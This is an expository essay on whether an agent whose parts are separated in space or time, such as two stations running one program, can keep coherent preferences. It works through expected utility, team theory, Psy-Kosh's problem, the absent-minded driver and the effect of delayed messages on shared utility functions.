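# Whether an agent with parts separated in space or time can keep coherent preferences

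## What are coherent preferences in an agent made of separate parts?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices ought to fit its beliefs and desires. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person, and the theory normally treats it as a single chooser who considers every option from one place and time. Many agents don't fit this model well. A program can run on several computers at once, and a person makes the choices of a lifetime one moment at a time. Can the parts of such an agent hold one consistent set of preferences, and has something gone wrong if they don't? Most of the tools for answering these questions come from work on how a single chooser should rank gambles.

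### Preference, utility and expected utility

To prefer one outcome to another is to judge it more desirable, or more worth choosing. Most philosophers use the word this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), while a view popular among economists equates preference with choice itself. If preference is choice, two parts of an agent that choose differently from the same options have different preferences by definition, and only the judgement reading leaves room to ask why they chose differently.

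A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Numbers that show only the order of preference aren't always enough to rank gambles. For example, one coin toss might lead to outcomes numbered 2 or 4, and another to outcomes numbered 0 or 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. But changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order and raises the second average to 5, which makes the second toss look better.

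Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used gambles to determine the distances between utilities. Suppose a shipment may deliver no crates of supplies, eight crates or twelve, and we assign a utility of 0 to none and 1 to twelve. We then find the gamble between none and twelve that the agent considers exactly as good as getting eight for certain. If that gamble offers a 3/4 chance of twelve, eight crates have a utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. This weighted average is the gamble's expected utility. In symbols, EU(L) = Σ p_k · u(O_k), where L is the gamble, p_k is the probability of outcome O_k, and u is the utility function.

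Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences can take this form, with the agent always favouring the higher expected utility, exactly when they meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two outcomes or gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. An agent with no view at all on eight crates now against twelve next month breaks this condition.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers twelve crates to eight, and eight to four, also prefers twelve to four.
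- Continuity: for any three outcomes ranked from worst to best, some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one. The 3/4 gamble above is an example.
- Independence: mixing the same third possibility into two options, at the same probability, leaves their order alone. An agent that prefers twelve crates to eight must also prefer a coin toss between twelve and none to a coin toss between eight and none.

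The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four standing challenges to expected utility: infinite value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. The best-known counterexample to independence, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, uses a hundred numbered tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. If both options instead pay nothing on those 66 tickets, many of the same people prefer 33 tickets at $2,500 to 34 tickets at $2,400. Both options changed in the same way, so under independence the preference should stay the same, and no utility function fits both choices. Whether these people are making a mistake is still disputed.

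Assuming the four conditions hold, the parts of an agent have coherent preferences when one utility function over whole outcomes represents the preferences of every part. A whole outcome describes how things turn out everywhere and at all the times that matter, not just near the part that is choosing.

### Two stations with one stock

Stations A and B lie ten light-minutes apart. They run the same program and share one stock of twelve crates, and either can send orders about where the crates go. A question from A takes ten minutes to reach B and the answer takes another ten, so when a decision is urgent, each station has to act before it can consult the other.

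Each station is a part of the agent, where a part is anything that chooses on the agent's behalf from one place or at one time. Copies are parts too. An agent about to be duplicated will soon have two parts, which start with the same memories and then diverge. A person's self tomorrow is also a part, since it chooses for the same person as today's self but at a different time. In an old example, Homer's Ulysses would most like to hear the Sirens freely and then go home, but he predicts before sailing that once he hears them he will want to stay on their island for good. He settles for his second choice, getting home with some humiliation, by having his crew tie him to the mast. The earlier Ulysses could bind the later one, who had no such power over him. The stations are more equal, since neither comes before the other.

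Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Joe Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021), suggested thinking of an agent as the algorithm that its instances carry out, rather than as one instance in control of the rest. On that view, stations A and B are one agent because they run the same program, but this does not guarantee that they have the same preferences.

### Why the stations might choose differently

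Suppose both stations want as many crates as possible to arrive, no matter where, and share the utilities worked out above (0 for no crates, 3/4 for eight, 1 for twelve). A convoy can take a fast route, which delivers all twelve crates in calm conditions and none in a solar storm, or a slow route, which delivers eight whatever happens. Station A's instruments show nothing unusual, so it puts the chance of a storm at one in ten. The fast route then has an expected utility of 0.9, compared with 0.75 for the slow one, so A orders the fast route. Station B has just recorded a flare and puts the chance at one in two, which lowers the fast route's expected utility to 0.5, so B orders the slow route.

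The two stations have the same desires but different information. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory represents desires and beliefs separately. An act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and an agent values the act f at U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) · P(s), where u measures how much it desires each outcome and P how likely it thinks each state s is. A and B share u but differ in P. The two routes have equal value when the chance of a storm is one in four, and the stations' estimates fall on either side of that figure. If A had seen the flare, it would have ordered the slow route too.

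A lost message can lead the stations to conflicting actions even when their instruments agree. One convoy is enough to carry the stock, and a second would only burn fuel. At noon A decides to send a convoy and radios B not to send one, but the message never arrives. At a quarter past twelve B, unaware of A's decision, sends a convoy too. A message is one more piece of information, but it deserves separate treatment because it can fail without the sender's knowledge. A cannot receive an acknowledgement before twenty past twelve, by which time B's convoy has left. Better instruments would have settled the argument over the storm, but they would not prevent the second convoy.

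The remaining possibility is that the stations have different preferences. If A prefers crates at A and B prefers crates at B, they will send conflicting orders even if they pool every reading and receive every message. A rough way to diagnose a disagreement is therefore to ask whether the stations would still disagree if each knew everything the other knows.

A single order rarely reveals its cause. B's choice of the slow route is equally consistent with two explanations. B may share A's utilities but think a storm is more likely than A does. Or B may share A's estimate of one in ten but give eight crates a utility of 0.95, so that it prefers eight for certain to a 0.9 chance of twelve. In the second case, B still prefers twelve crates to eight and eight to none, as A does. Two parts can therefore rank every certain outcome alike and disagree only when a choice involves a gamble.

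Parts can store different utility numbers and still have the same preferences, because utility numbers have no natural zero or unit. For example, a station that scores the three outcomes 1, 4 and 5 has the same preferences as one that scores them 0, 3/4 and 1. Multiplying the second set of scores by four and adding one gives the first, and this doesn't change the ranking of any gambles.

### One program, two aims

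Stations running the same program can have different preferences, depending on how the program states the aim. The scores below show how each station would rate three ways of dividing the crates under two versions of the program.

| Division of the crates | "Maximise supplies at station A": A's score | The same aim: B's score | "Maximise supplies here": A's score | The same aim: B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
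| Twelve to A | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Six to each | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twelve to B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

If A and B both have the goal "supplies at station A", B works to fill A's stores and the two never disagree about where a crate should go. If the goal is "supplies here", each crate A gains from the shared stock is one B loses. A and B still have identical code, but "here" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. A commenter on Wei Dai's forum post *Where do selfish values come from?* compared this to a file offset, a number that specifies a location in a computer's storage. The same number picks out different data on another machine.

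Identical programs guarantee identical output from identical input. The forum post *notes on can you control the past* describes one person with two bodies ten light-years apart, which move in the same way until they observe different things. But behaving the same way doesn't prove that two parts have the same aim. Two stations with the "here" program may both transmit the order "send all twelve crates here", and no depot could carry out both orders, because "here" means a different place for each station.

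The same discussion under Wei Dai's post includes a version of the problem with a copy instead of a station. An egoist is about to be copied, and afterwards one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist hopes that the copy will choose the two units, since both copies are its future selves. The copy, also an egoist, takes the one unit for itself. Neither is wrong about the size of the rewards. Their preferences differ because the original egoist counts both copies as "me", while the copy counts only itself.

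### Two tests for the parts

An agent with parts passes the ranking test if its parts rank whole outcomes the same way, including gambles over whole outcomes at stated odds. Stating the odds keeps differences in the parts' information from affecting the comparison. A plan is a list of what the agent does at each point of choice, and the agent passes the plan test if the separate choices of its parts together form a plan that all of them would have picked.

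An agent can pass either test and fail the other. The stations that sent two convoys ranked the outcomes in the same order but still produced a result that neither wanted. Stations with the "here" program fail the ranking test, but if the only possible divisions are four crates each and six crates each, both will order six.

Sources disagree about how serious a fault it is to fail the plan test, and a variant of the copying case shows why. In this variant, stations A and B can each either draw one crate for themselves or release two crates to the other. Each gets one more crate by drawing, whatever the other does, but each gets two crates if both release and only one if both draw. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of individually sensible choices that are jointly bad. The blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* cites it as a case where we should expect acts not to combine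 into the best plan, because the preferences at the different points of choice are not aligned. The post also rejects the general principle that a rational agent's acts must combine in this way, arguing that a chooser controls only its current choice. *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a forum post, supports a different verdict for stations that run the same program. On its account, choosing a program's output also settles what happens wherever another program is bound to give the same output. A station that reasons this way compares two crates each with one crate each, so it releases. The result of the plan test can therefore depend on the rule by which the parts decide, even when their preferences stay the same.

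Parts can also fail to be coherent together when they want the same things and know the same things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* retells a case from the philosopher John Broome, in which God commands Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are so different that neither is better, yet they are not equally good. Abraham may then reasonably set out, and at the foot of the mountain he may just as reasonably turn back. But turning back there is worse than never having left, because the journey has already damaged the trust between father and son. Abraham has the same ranking at home and at the mountain, but it doesn't compare obeying God with saving Isaac. The ranking is therefore incomplete, and no utility function represents it. Two reasonable choices can then lead to an outcome that Abraham ranks below staying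 at home, both before he leaves and when he reaches the mountain.

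## Can parts with one goal but different information act as one?

Suppose stations A and B have coherent preferences and start with the same probabilities. Each then reads its own instruments and must act before it can hear from the other. Economists call such a group a team. Jacob Marschak began to study teams in the 1950s, and he and Roy Radner wrote the standard treatment, *Economic Theory of Teams*, in 1972. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may base them on different information. He places team theory between decision theory and game theory. A team has several decision-makers, as a game does, but they have no conflicting interests to bargain over.

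### Finding the best policy

Let s be the state of the world, P(s) its probability, and y_i(s) what part i observes when the state is s. Part i follows a rule δ_i, which turns each possible observation into an action. A policy is a rule, fixed in advance, that says what each part does for each thing it might observe, so here it is the whole list from δ_1 to δ_n. The team looks for the policy that maximises

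Σ_s P(s) · u(δ_1(y_1(s)), …, δ_n(y_n(s)), s).

This is ordinary expected utility, except that part 1's action may depend only on y_1, part 2's only on y_2, and so on. A single chooser in one place could make every action depend on every observation.

For example, say a ship in distress lies within reach of both stations. A rescue is worth 10, whether one rocket arrives or two. Each launch lowers the total payoff by 4, and a rocket launched in a storm fails. Each station has a storm overhead with probability 1/2, independently of the other, and sees only its own weather. The table compares the policy "launch if your own sky is clear" with what the stations could do if they could message each other instantly.

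| Weather (each row has probability 1/4) | Each launches when clear | With instant messages |
|---|---|---|
| Clear at both | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Clear at A only | 6 | 6 |
| Clear at B only | 6 | 6 |
| Storm at both | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | 3.5 | 4.5 |

No other policy without messages beats 3.5. Launching into a storm only wastes 4, and if one station never launches, the expected value falls to 1/2 × 6 = 3. The stations have the same preferences in both columns. They lose 1 on average because both skies are clear a quarter of the time, and they then waste 4 by launching an unnecessary rocket.

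A single one-way signal would recover the whole loss. If A launches whenever its sky is clear and instantly tells B whether it has done so, B can launch only when it is needed, and A never has to learn anything about B's weather. Theodore Groves's article *Incentives in Teams* treats the rules for gathering and passing on information as part of what a team chooses, alongside its rules for acting. On that accounting an instant link is worth buying at any price below 1 per rescue. (Stations ten light-minutes apart can't buy one, of course, and a delayed message brings difficulties of its own.)

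The best policy may also give the two stations different jobs. If each launch costs 6 instead of 4, having both stations launch whenever clear is worth 7.5 − 6 = 1.5, while having only A do so is worth 1/2 × 4 = 2. A program running at both stations can follow the better policy only if it can read which station it is on. Otherwise, its best policy is to launch in clear weather with probability 0.8, which is worth 1.6.

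### When no part can improve the policy alone

One way to look for a good policy is to let each station adjust its own rule while the other's stays fixed, and to stop when neither can gain. This search can miss a better policy. Suppose instead that the rescue needs two rockets and each launch costs 1. If both stations launch when clear, both rockets succeed a quarter of the time, and the expected value is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. If neither station ever launches, the value is 0, but neither can improve on that alone, because a single rocket costs 1 and saves nobody. Only changing both rules at once would help.

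Radner proved in 1962 that, some technical conditions aside, the stations can't get stuck like this if three conditions hold. First, no part's action affects what another part observes. Second, the utility function is concave in all the actions taken together, meaning that an even blend of two sets of actions is worth at least the average of their values. Third, the utility function is smooth, meaning it has no kinks. Expected utility then forms a single smooth hill over the space of policies. If the hill is level in the direction of each part's rule, it is level in every direction, which happens only at the top. So when no part can improve expected utility by changing its own rule, the parts can't improve it by changing their rules together.

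Launching doesn't satisfy these conditions, since a station either launches or doesn't, with no intermediate options to blend. Even when amounts are divisible, a kink in the utility function can also leave the stations stuck. Suppose A supplies a tonnes of fuel and B supplies b tonnes of oxidiser, up to ten tonnes each, and the utility is 3 × min(a, b) − a − b. At one tonne each, the utility is 1. It falls to 0 if A alone adds a tonne, and to −1 if A alone withdraws its tonne. If both add a tonne, it rises to 2, and at ten tonnes each it reaches 10. The stations could get stuck at any matched pair of amounts below ten.

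Hans Witsenhausen's 1968 paper *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* shows why it matters that actions not affect observations. In terms of the stations, a supply pod lies at a random distance from a marker, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. A knows exactly where the pod is and can push it, with a penalty of 0.04 times the square of the push. B then sees the pod's new position through noise with a standard deviation of 1 and sends a tug, with a penalty equal to the square of the distance by which the tug misses. These numbers are the usual benchmark values. If B knew everything A knew, A would leave the pod alone, B would send the tug straight to it, and the total penalty would be zero.

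Nonlinear rules beat the best linear ones here, though engineers had good reason to expect otherwise. A linear rule makes each push or destination a fixed multiple of what the station sees. Such rules are optimal for a single controller with full memory in problems with squared costs and bell-curve noise, and Radner had proved the same for teams whose observations don't depend on each other's actions. In this problem, the best linear rules cost about 0.96. If A instead pushes the pod to +5 or −5, whichever is on the pod's side of the marker, the cost falls to about 0.40. B can almost always tell +5 from −5 through the noise, so nearly all the remaining cost is A's fuel. Later numerical searches found rules with more parking places that lower the cost to about 0.17. Under these nonlinear rules, A uses the pod's position to send B a message, so the team has to design a code as well as the pushes.

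Finding the best policy can also take too long. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein studied teams that act over many steps. They proved that planning for two agents with separate, incomplete observations is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so no algorithm can solve every such problem in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. This result doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture, as many claims about hard problems do. The corresponding problem for a single agent that sees the whole state at every step can be solved within such a time.

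Suppose each station reads "clear" or "storm" every hour for five hours and decides after each reading whether to launch. At the time of a decision, it may have seen any of 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 sequences of readings, so there are 2^62 possible rules for one station and 2^124 policies for the pair. A lone planner can often avoid searching through so many by summarizing its past readings as probabilities for the current state. A must also consider B's possible histories, because B's next action depends on everything B has seen. Two stations can have perfectly coherent preferences and still have no practical way to find the policy that best satisfies them. Bernstein and colleagues' theorem concerns the worst case, though, and the one-shot rescue, with its sixteen policies, is trivial to solve.

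### Choosing from local information

Once the stations have a policy, neither needs to know the whole situation to carry it out. John Wentworth's forum post *Distributed Decisions* contrasts a company, whose cashiers and advertising staff mostly act on what they see, with the usual model of an agent that feeds every observation into one central store of beliefs. It also describes two friends who want to watch a film. One checks Netflix, and the other searches a parent's pile of DVDs and then checks Netflix too. A single person who checked Netflix twice like this would have forgotten something, but two people may sensibly repeat a search if comparing notes takes longer than looking.

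Wentworth argues that such a group can still maximise expected utility, which is a sum over states. If A sees a clear sky, the action it takes now makes no difference in the states where A sees a storm, so A can drop those terms from the sum. Dividing the remaining sum by the probability of a clear sky gives a conditional expectation without changing which action is best. Each part therefore maximises expected utility given its own information, including its expectations about what the other parts will do. In the original rescue problem, A sees a clear sky and expects B to launch in clear weather. Launching is then worth 10 − 4 − 1/2 × 4 = 4, and holding back is worth 1/2 × 6 = 3, so A launches.

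The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that A takes B's rule as given, so if the stations have settled on a poor policy that neither can improve alone, A will find no reason to change it. The second is that A's choice has no effect in the states A has ruled out. Wentworth mentions that some problems in decision theory break the second assumption, but leaves them aside.

Parts can also pass each other short summaries. In Wentworth's company, a cashier in New York doesn't need to know how an assembly line in Shenzhen works. But if one step on the line costs ten cents more per item, the shops must charge about ten cents more, and if the line makes 10,000 fewer items, they must sell 10,000 fewer. He suggests that we call money and stock resources because they carry this small amount of information between distant decisions. He regards this as an intuitive story that still needs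 a rigorous version, and in the discussion he agreed that a resource must be more than a well-preserved summary.

A related claim from forum discussions is that parts can't act as one if their actions are independent, meaning that one part's action gives no information about another's. The rescue is a counterexample if the claim is taken literally. The storms are independent, so under the best policy A and B each launch half the time, and A's launch doesn't change the probability that B launches. The claim makes more sense for an observer who is unsure what the stations are trying to do. Suppose the observer thinks a launch is equally likely to cost 4 or 12. Neither station would launch at a cost of 12, so the observer puts the chance that B launches at 1/4. Once the observer sees A launch, the cost must be 4, and the chance for B rises to 1/2. A's launch is evidence about B's because both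 stations act on the same utility function.

### Psy-Kosh's problem

A part that follows Wentworth's recipe a little carelessly can reverse a policy it endorsed minutes earlier, even though its goal hasn't changed. The forum thread *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* gives the best-known example. Ten people who care about the same charity go into separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a fair coin. The organiser randomly picks one person as a "decider" if the coin lands heads, and nine if it lands tails. Each person learns only whether they are a decider, and each decider then answers "yea" or "nay". If every decider says "yea", the charity gets $1,000 on tails and $100 on heads. If they all say "nay", it gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

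Before the toss, "yea" from everyone is worth 1/2 × 1,000 + 1/2 × 100 = 550 and "nay" is worth 700, so the ten should agree on "nay". One of them then learns that she is a decider. The chance of this was 9/10 on tails and 1/10 on heads, so by Bayes' rule her probability for tails becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. For her, "yea" is now worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = 910, which beats 700. Every other decider can make the same calculation. If they all act on it, the group ends up with the policy it valued at 550 before the toss.

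These round numbers come from a restatement of a problem that Psy-Kosh, a forum user, posed in a comment titled *Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*. The comment replied to a puzzle by Eliezer Yudkowsky about a person copied into green and red rooms. Psy-Kosh replaced the copies with twenty ordinary people who draw marbles from a bucket. A coin decides whether the bucket holds 18 green marbles and 2 red or the reverse. Everyone with a green marble must say whether to give $1 to each green-holder and take $3 from each red-holder, and the deal goes ahead only if they all agree. It yields 18 − 6 = $12 with the mostly green bucket and 2 − 54 = −$52 with the other. Before the draw, its expected value is −$20. A person holding a green marble computes 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = $5.60 and wants to accept. The reversal occurs even though no one is copied, so copying can't be its cause.

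Several people in the discussion of the restated problem traced the mistake to the figure of 910, which is correct only if the other deciders also say "yea". Let p be the chance that the eight others, if they exist, all say "yea" when she does, and q the chance that they all say "nay" when she does. Then "yea" is worth 10 + 900p to her and "nay" is worth 70 + 630q. If the others will say the agreed "nay" whatever she does, "yea" is worth only 10 and "nay" is worth 700, so she has no reason to depart from the plan. If the others will all say "yea", she should say it too, since "yea" is then worth 910 and "nay" only 70. Universal "yea" is therefore like the stations that never launch, in that no one can improve the result by changing her own choice, but the group could do better by changing together.

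Her choice reverses only when she compares $910 with $700, which assumes that her answer determines everyone else's. It may well do so if they all reason alike. But then her answer also determines what happens in the cases where someone else is the only decider, and she excluded those cases when she learned that she was a decider. Changing everyone's answer from "nay" to "yea" gains $300 on tails and loses $600 on heads. At even odds, that is an average loss of $150. At nine to one in favor of tails, it looks like an average gain of $210, because nine people do the calculation on tails and only one does it on heads.

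One repair is to divide credit for the donation among the deciders. Each of the nine deciders on tails counts a ninth of it, while the lone decider on heads counts the whole sum. "Yea" is then worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = 110, and "nay" is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = 140. These are a fifth of 550 and 700 because there are five deciders on average. According to Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a division of responsibility like this for the version with copies. Yudkowsky's first reaction was distaste.

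Her updated belief about the coin is correct. In the longer discussion of *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, Psy-Kosh kept the updated probability and argued that odd payout rules can change what we should do without changing what we should believe. Yudkowsky pointed out there that the puzzle disappears if the organiser asks one person at random. In that case, accepting on green is worth 1/2 × 0.9 × 12 − 1/2 × 0.1 × 52 = 2.80 beforehand, half of the 5.60 computed on seeing green, because the person draws green half the time. Both numbers are positive, so the plan and the later choice agree. The conflict arises when the number of people who answer depends on the coin.

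The alternative is to choose a policy beforehand and keep to it. A forum user called Benja formalized this in a small theory, *SUDT*, which picks the policy with the highest expected utility under the original probabilities. In Benja's version of the problem, there are a million people and a coin that lands heads only once in a thousand tosses. Everyone must answer if it lands heads, but only one randomly chosen person must answer if it lands tails. The outcome is good if the answers match the coin and disastrous otherwise. A person who has to answer should now believe in heads at odds of about a thousand to one. But a policy of everyone saying tails succeeds 999 times in a thousand. If people use their updated beliefs and assume that all the others will answer as they do, they will say heads and succeed only once in a thousand times.

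### The absent-minded driver

The same reversal can happen to one person over a single evening. In Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, a man in a bar plans his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he ends up at a motel (payoff 1). He knows that he is absent-minded and that, when he reaches an exit, he won't be able to tell whether he has already passed one.

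He can't plan to do different things at exits that look the same to him. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p² on average. This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3. A fair coin toss at each exit would give 1.25.

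Then he reaches an exit. His plan is to continue with probability 2/3, so he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, and he puts the chance that this is the first at 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 3/5. If he could now choose a new p for this exit and any later one, his expected payoff would be 3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p). This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 under his original plan. He now seems to have a reason to exit with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3, even though he wants exactly what he wanted in the bar and has learned nothing surprising, since he was certain to reach an exit.

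The reversal is starker without randomising. Having planned to continue, he gives each exit a chance of 1/2, so exiting looks worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, compared with 1 for continuing to the motel. But if he is the kind of person who exits when he thinks this way, he would already have left at the first exit. So he must be at the first exit, and he should continue. But if he is the kind of person who continues, he could be at either exit, and exiting looks better again.

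Piccione and Rubinstein also describe John Isbell's 1957 reading of such problems, in which the decision-maker is an organisation of agents who share the same interests and act on different occasions. On that reading, the driver is a team with a part at each exit. The two parts see the same thing, so they must follow the same rule. Isbell also proved that randomising can do better than every fixed plan only when an agent may face the same situation twice on one path without knowing it.

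### What does one choice settle?

The many proposed remedies for the driver's reversal differ mainly in how much they let him settle with one choice. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997), a reply to critics, sorts the proposals on this basis. The table lists the main assumptions for both problems.

| What one choice settles | How the part counts possibilities | Driver's chance of continuing | Deciders' answer |
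|---|---|---|---|
| Every act under the shared policy | Original probabilities | 2/3 | "Nay" |
| This act alone | One for each exit reached, or each decider | 2/3 | Whatever the others say |
| This act and any later ones, or every decider's answer | One for each exit reached, or each decider | 4/9 | "Yea" |

A 4/9 chance of continuing is the only one the driver would not want to revise on reaching an exit, given the beliefs that go with it. Evaluated at the bar, before he sets off, it has an expected payoff of 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the 4/3 he could have had. In both problems the trouble comes from weighting tails, or the second exit, by how many times somebody stands there, and then crediting each of those people or moments with the result of all of them together.

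The driver avoids this problem if he chooses a policy in the bar and simply carries it out at the exit. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the best advance plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", though they hold no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. Such commitment is demanding, because the driver must be able to make the plan before setting out and then stick to it when a calculation seems to favour something else. Philosophers and forum writers call an agent updateless if it routinely chooses this way. Whether an agent would rewrite itself to be updateless is a separate question.

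Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. On their analysis, a driver at one exit can decide only what happens there. He takes his behaviour at the other exit as given, but knows that he would reason the same way there. Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Exiting now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5. Since he is indifferent, he has no reason to abandon the plan. If he expected any other probability, he would prefer one action outright and so contradict what he expected of himself. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion note by the same three economists, concludes that the decision that is optimal at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage.

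Piccione and Rubinstein found these assumptions plausible but not compelling. Their critics had called controlling one exit from another a "mysterious psychic process". They asked in return what process would lead a driver to believe that a change of mind now is a one-off, when he will soon face an identical exit in an identical state of mind. Aumann, Hart and Perry's test also has a weakness that Radner's conditions rule out for some teams. The best plan passes the test, but in other problems an inferior plan can pass too, because the driver changes only one act at a time. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied that an absent-minded driver can coordinate his actions only before he sets out. That is a reasonable answer, but it means he has to find a good plan before he leaves the bar.

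Whether a choice can change what a later self does can depend on what that self can observe or be told. Pierpaolo Battigalli argued that a decision-maker can't direct a later self to depart from a plan if that self can't observe the departure. Piccione and Rubinstein answered with the example of an officer who can't describe the battlefield he sees to the artillery, but can still order it to fire. Similarly, a station could have enough bandwidth to send "launch" but not its weather data. Itzhak Gilboa modelled the driver as two separate agents, each equally likely to come first, who take each other's behaviour as given. His model allows a solution in which one agent always exits and the other always continues, with an average payoff of 2. The actual driver can't achieve this because he can't tell his two selves apart.

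More recent work pairs each view of choice with a way of forming beliefs. Causal decision theory considers only what an act causes, while evidential decision theory also considers what the act indicates about other things, including what the driver does at the other exit. Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver reasons causally and counts each exit he reaches. An evidential driver can get the right answer by counting trips instead. He gives each possible trip its original probability and divides that probability among the exits he reaches on it. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern had observed in the 1997 debate that with this second method the plan has the same expected value at an exit as in the bar. The driver therefore maximises 4p − 3p² again and gets 2/3.

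Mixing the pairs can cost money. Suppose a driver is equally likely to be on a road with one exit or a road with two, and always continues. At every exit somebody offers him a bet that wins him $1.10 if he is on the short road and loses him $1 if he isn't. If he counts trips, he puts the chance of the short road at 1/2, so he always accepts if he considers each bet on its own. But on the long road he loses twice, so the bets cost him 45 cents a trip on average. Piccione and Rubinstein describe this as a sort of money pump, although he comes out ahead half the time. A causal driver who counts exits puts the chance of the short road at 1/3 and refuses. An evidential driver who counts trips also refuses, because he treats accepting now as accepting at every exit.

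In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), Emanuel Tewolde, Caspar Oesterheld, Vincent Conitzer and Paul Goldberg worked out how these pairings relate to the best policy. They translated finding the best policy into finding the highest point of a polynomial, such as 4p − 3p² for the driver. The evidential method finds points that no change at a single kind of situation can improve. The causal method can also find points that small changes can't improve but larger ones can. Every best policy meets both conditions, but other policies can too, so neither method guarantees that the parts will find the best one. Finding the best policy is also computationally hard in general, as it is for Bernstein and colleagues' teams.

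Parts that are separate people can't assume that their choices move together. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory extends its treatment of identical agents to different ones by relying on what he calls self-confirming linkings. If each agent expects the others' decisions to match its own and acts accordingly, the decisions will match. He offers the theory as a practical way to secure certain gains and doesn't claim that it is the ideal decision theory. The ten deciders could use it to settle on "nay", but nothing forces any of them to take part.

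The link is easier to justify when the stations run the same program. In the rescue that needs two rockets, suppose each station chooses for the program as a whole, as it did when it released crates to the other. Never launching is worth 0 and launching when clear is worth 1.5, so they launch and avoid the trap that arises when each treats the other's choice as fixed. When one rocket is enough and each launch reduces the value by 6, the stations need different jobs, and leaving all launches to A is exactly as good as leaving them all to B. If each copy of the program can read its own station's name, both copies will break the tie the same way. Benja concedes that separate people who can't talk to each other may have no way to settle on the same choice.

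## What do delayed and lost messages do to shared preferences?

Stations A and B can share a utility function without exchanging messages. Their builders only have to copy the same fixed, non-indexical function into both, such as one that counts each crate of medicine as two crates of food wherever it arrives. Both stations then rank every whole outcome the same way for as long as the copies stay intact. Delay still makes them less effective. In the rescue that needed one rocket, for example, the lack of instant messages left the team worse off by 1 on average, even though both stations had the same preferences.

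In *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, Gilbert and Lynch call a service trivial if the servers that run it never need to coordinate. Their example is a service that returns π to 100 decimal places. Each server can work out the right answer alone, so a broken network can't make two of them disagree. It also can't make stations disagree about a fixed utility function, but it can if the stations are able to amend the function.

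### Two amendments with no natural order

Suppose the builders let either station change the weight on medicine, which is currently 2. At noon A orders "double it". At 12:05, before A's order can arrive, B orders "set it to 3". If A's order applies first, the weight goes from 2 to 4 and then to 3. If B's applies first, it goes from 2 to 3 and then to 6. An agent with a weight of 3 chooses five crates of food over one crate of medicine, while an agent with a weight of 6 chooses the medicine.

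The simplest rule is for each station to apply orders as they come in.

| Time | Event | Weight at A | Weight at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | A orders "double it" | 4 | 2 |
| 12:05 | B orders "set it to 3" | 4 | 3 |
| 12:10 | A's order reaches B | 4 | 6 |
| 12:15 | B's order reaches A | 3 | 6 |

By 12:15 both stations know about both orders, yet they still hold different utility functions. This disagreement is permanent, unlike the one about the solar storm, which pooling their information would have settled.

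By the stations' own clocks, A gave its order first. But special relativity makes the order of two events depend on the observer's motion if no light signal could have travelled from one event to the other. For an observer moving from A towards B at speed v, the time from A's order to B's is

(Δt − vΔx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²),

where Δt is five minutes, Δx is ten light-minutes and c is the speed of light. At half the speed of light this is zero, so the two orders are simultaneous. At 60 per cent of the speed of light it is (5 − 6)/0.8 = −1.25 minutes, so B's order came first. If B had waited until 12:10, when A's message could reach it, every observer would have put A's order first.

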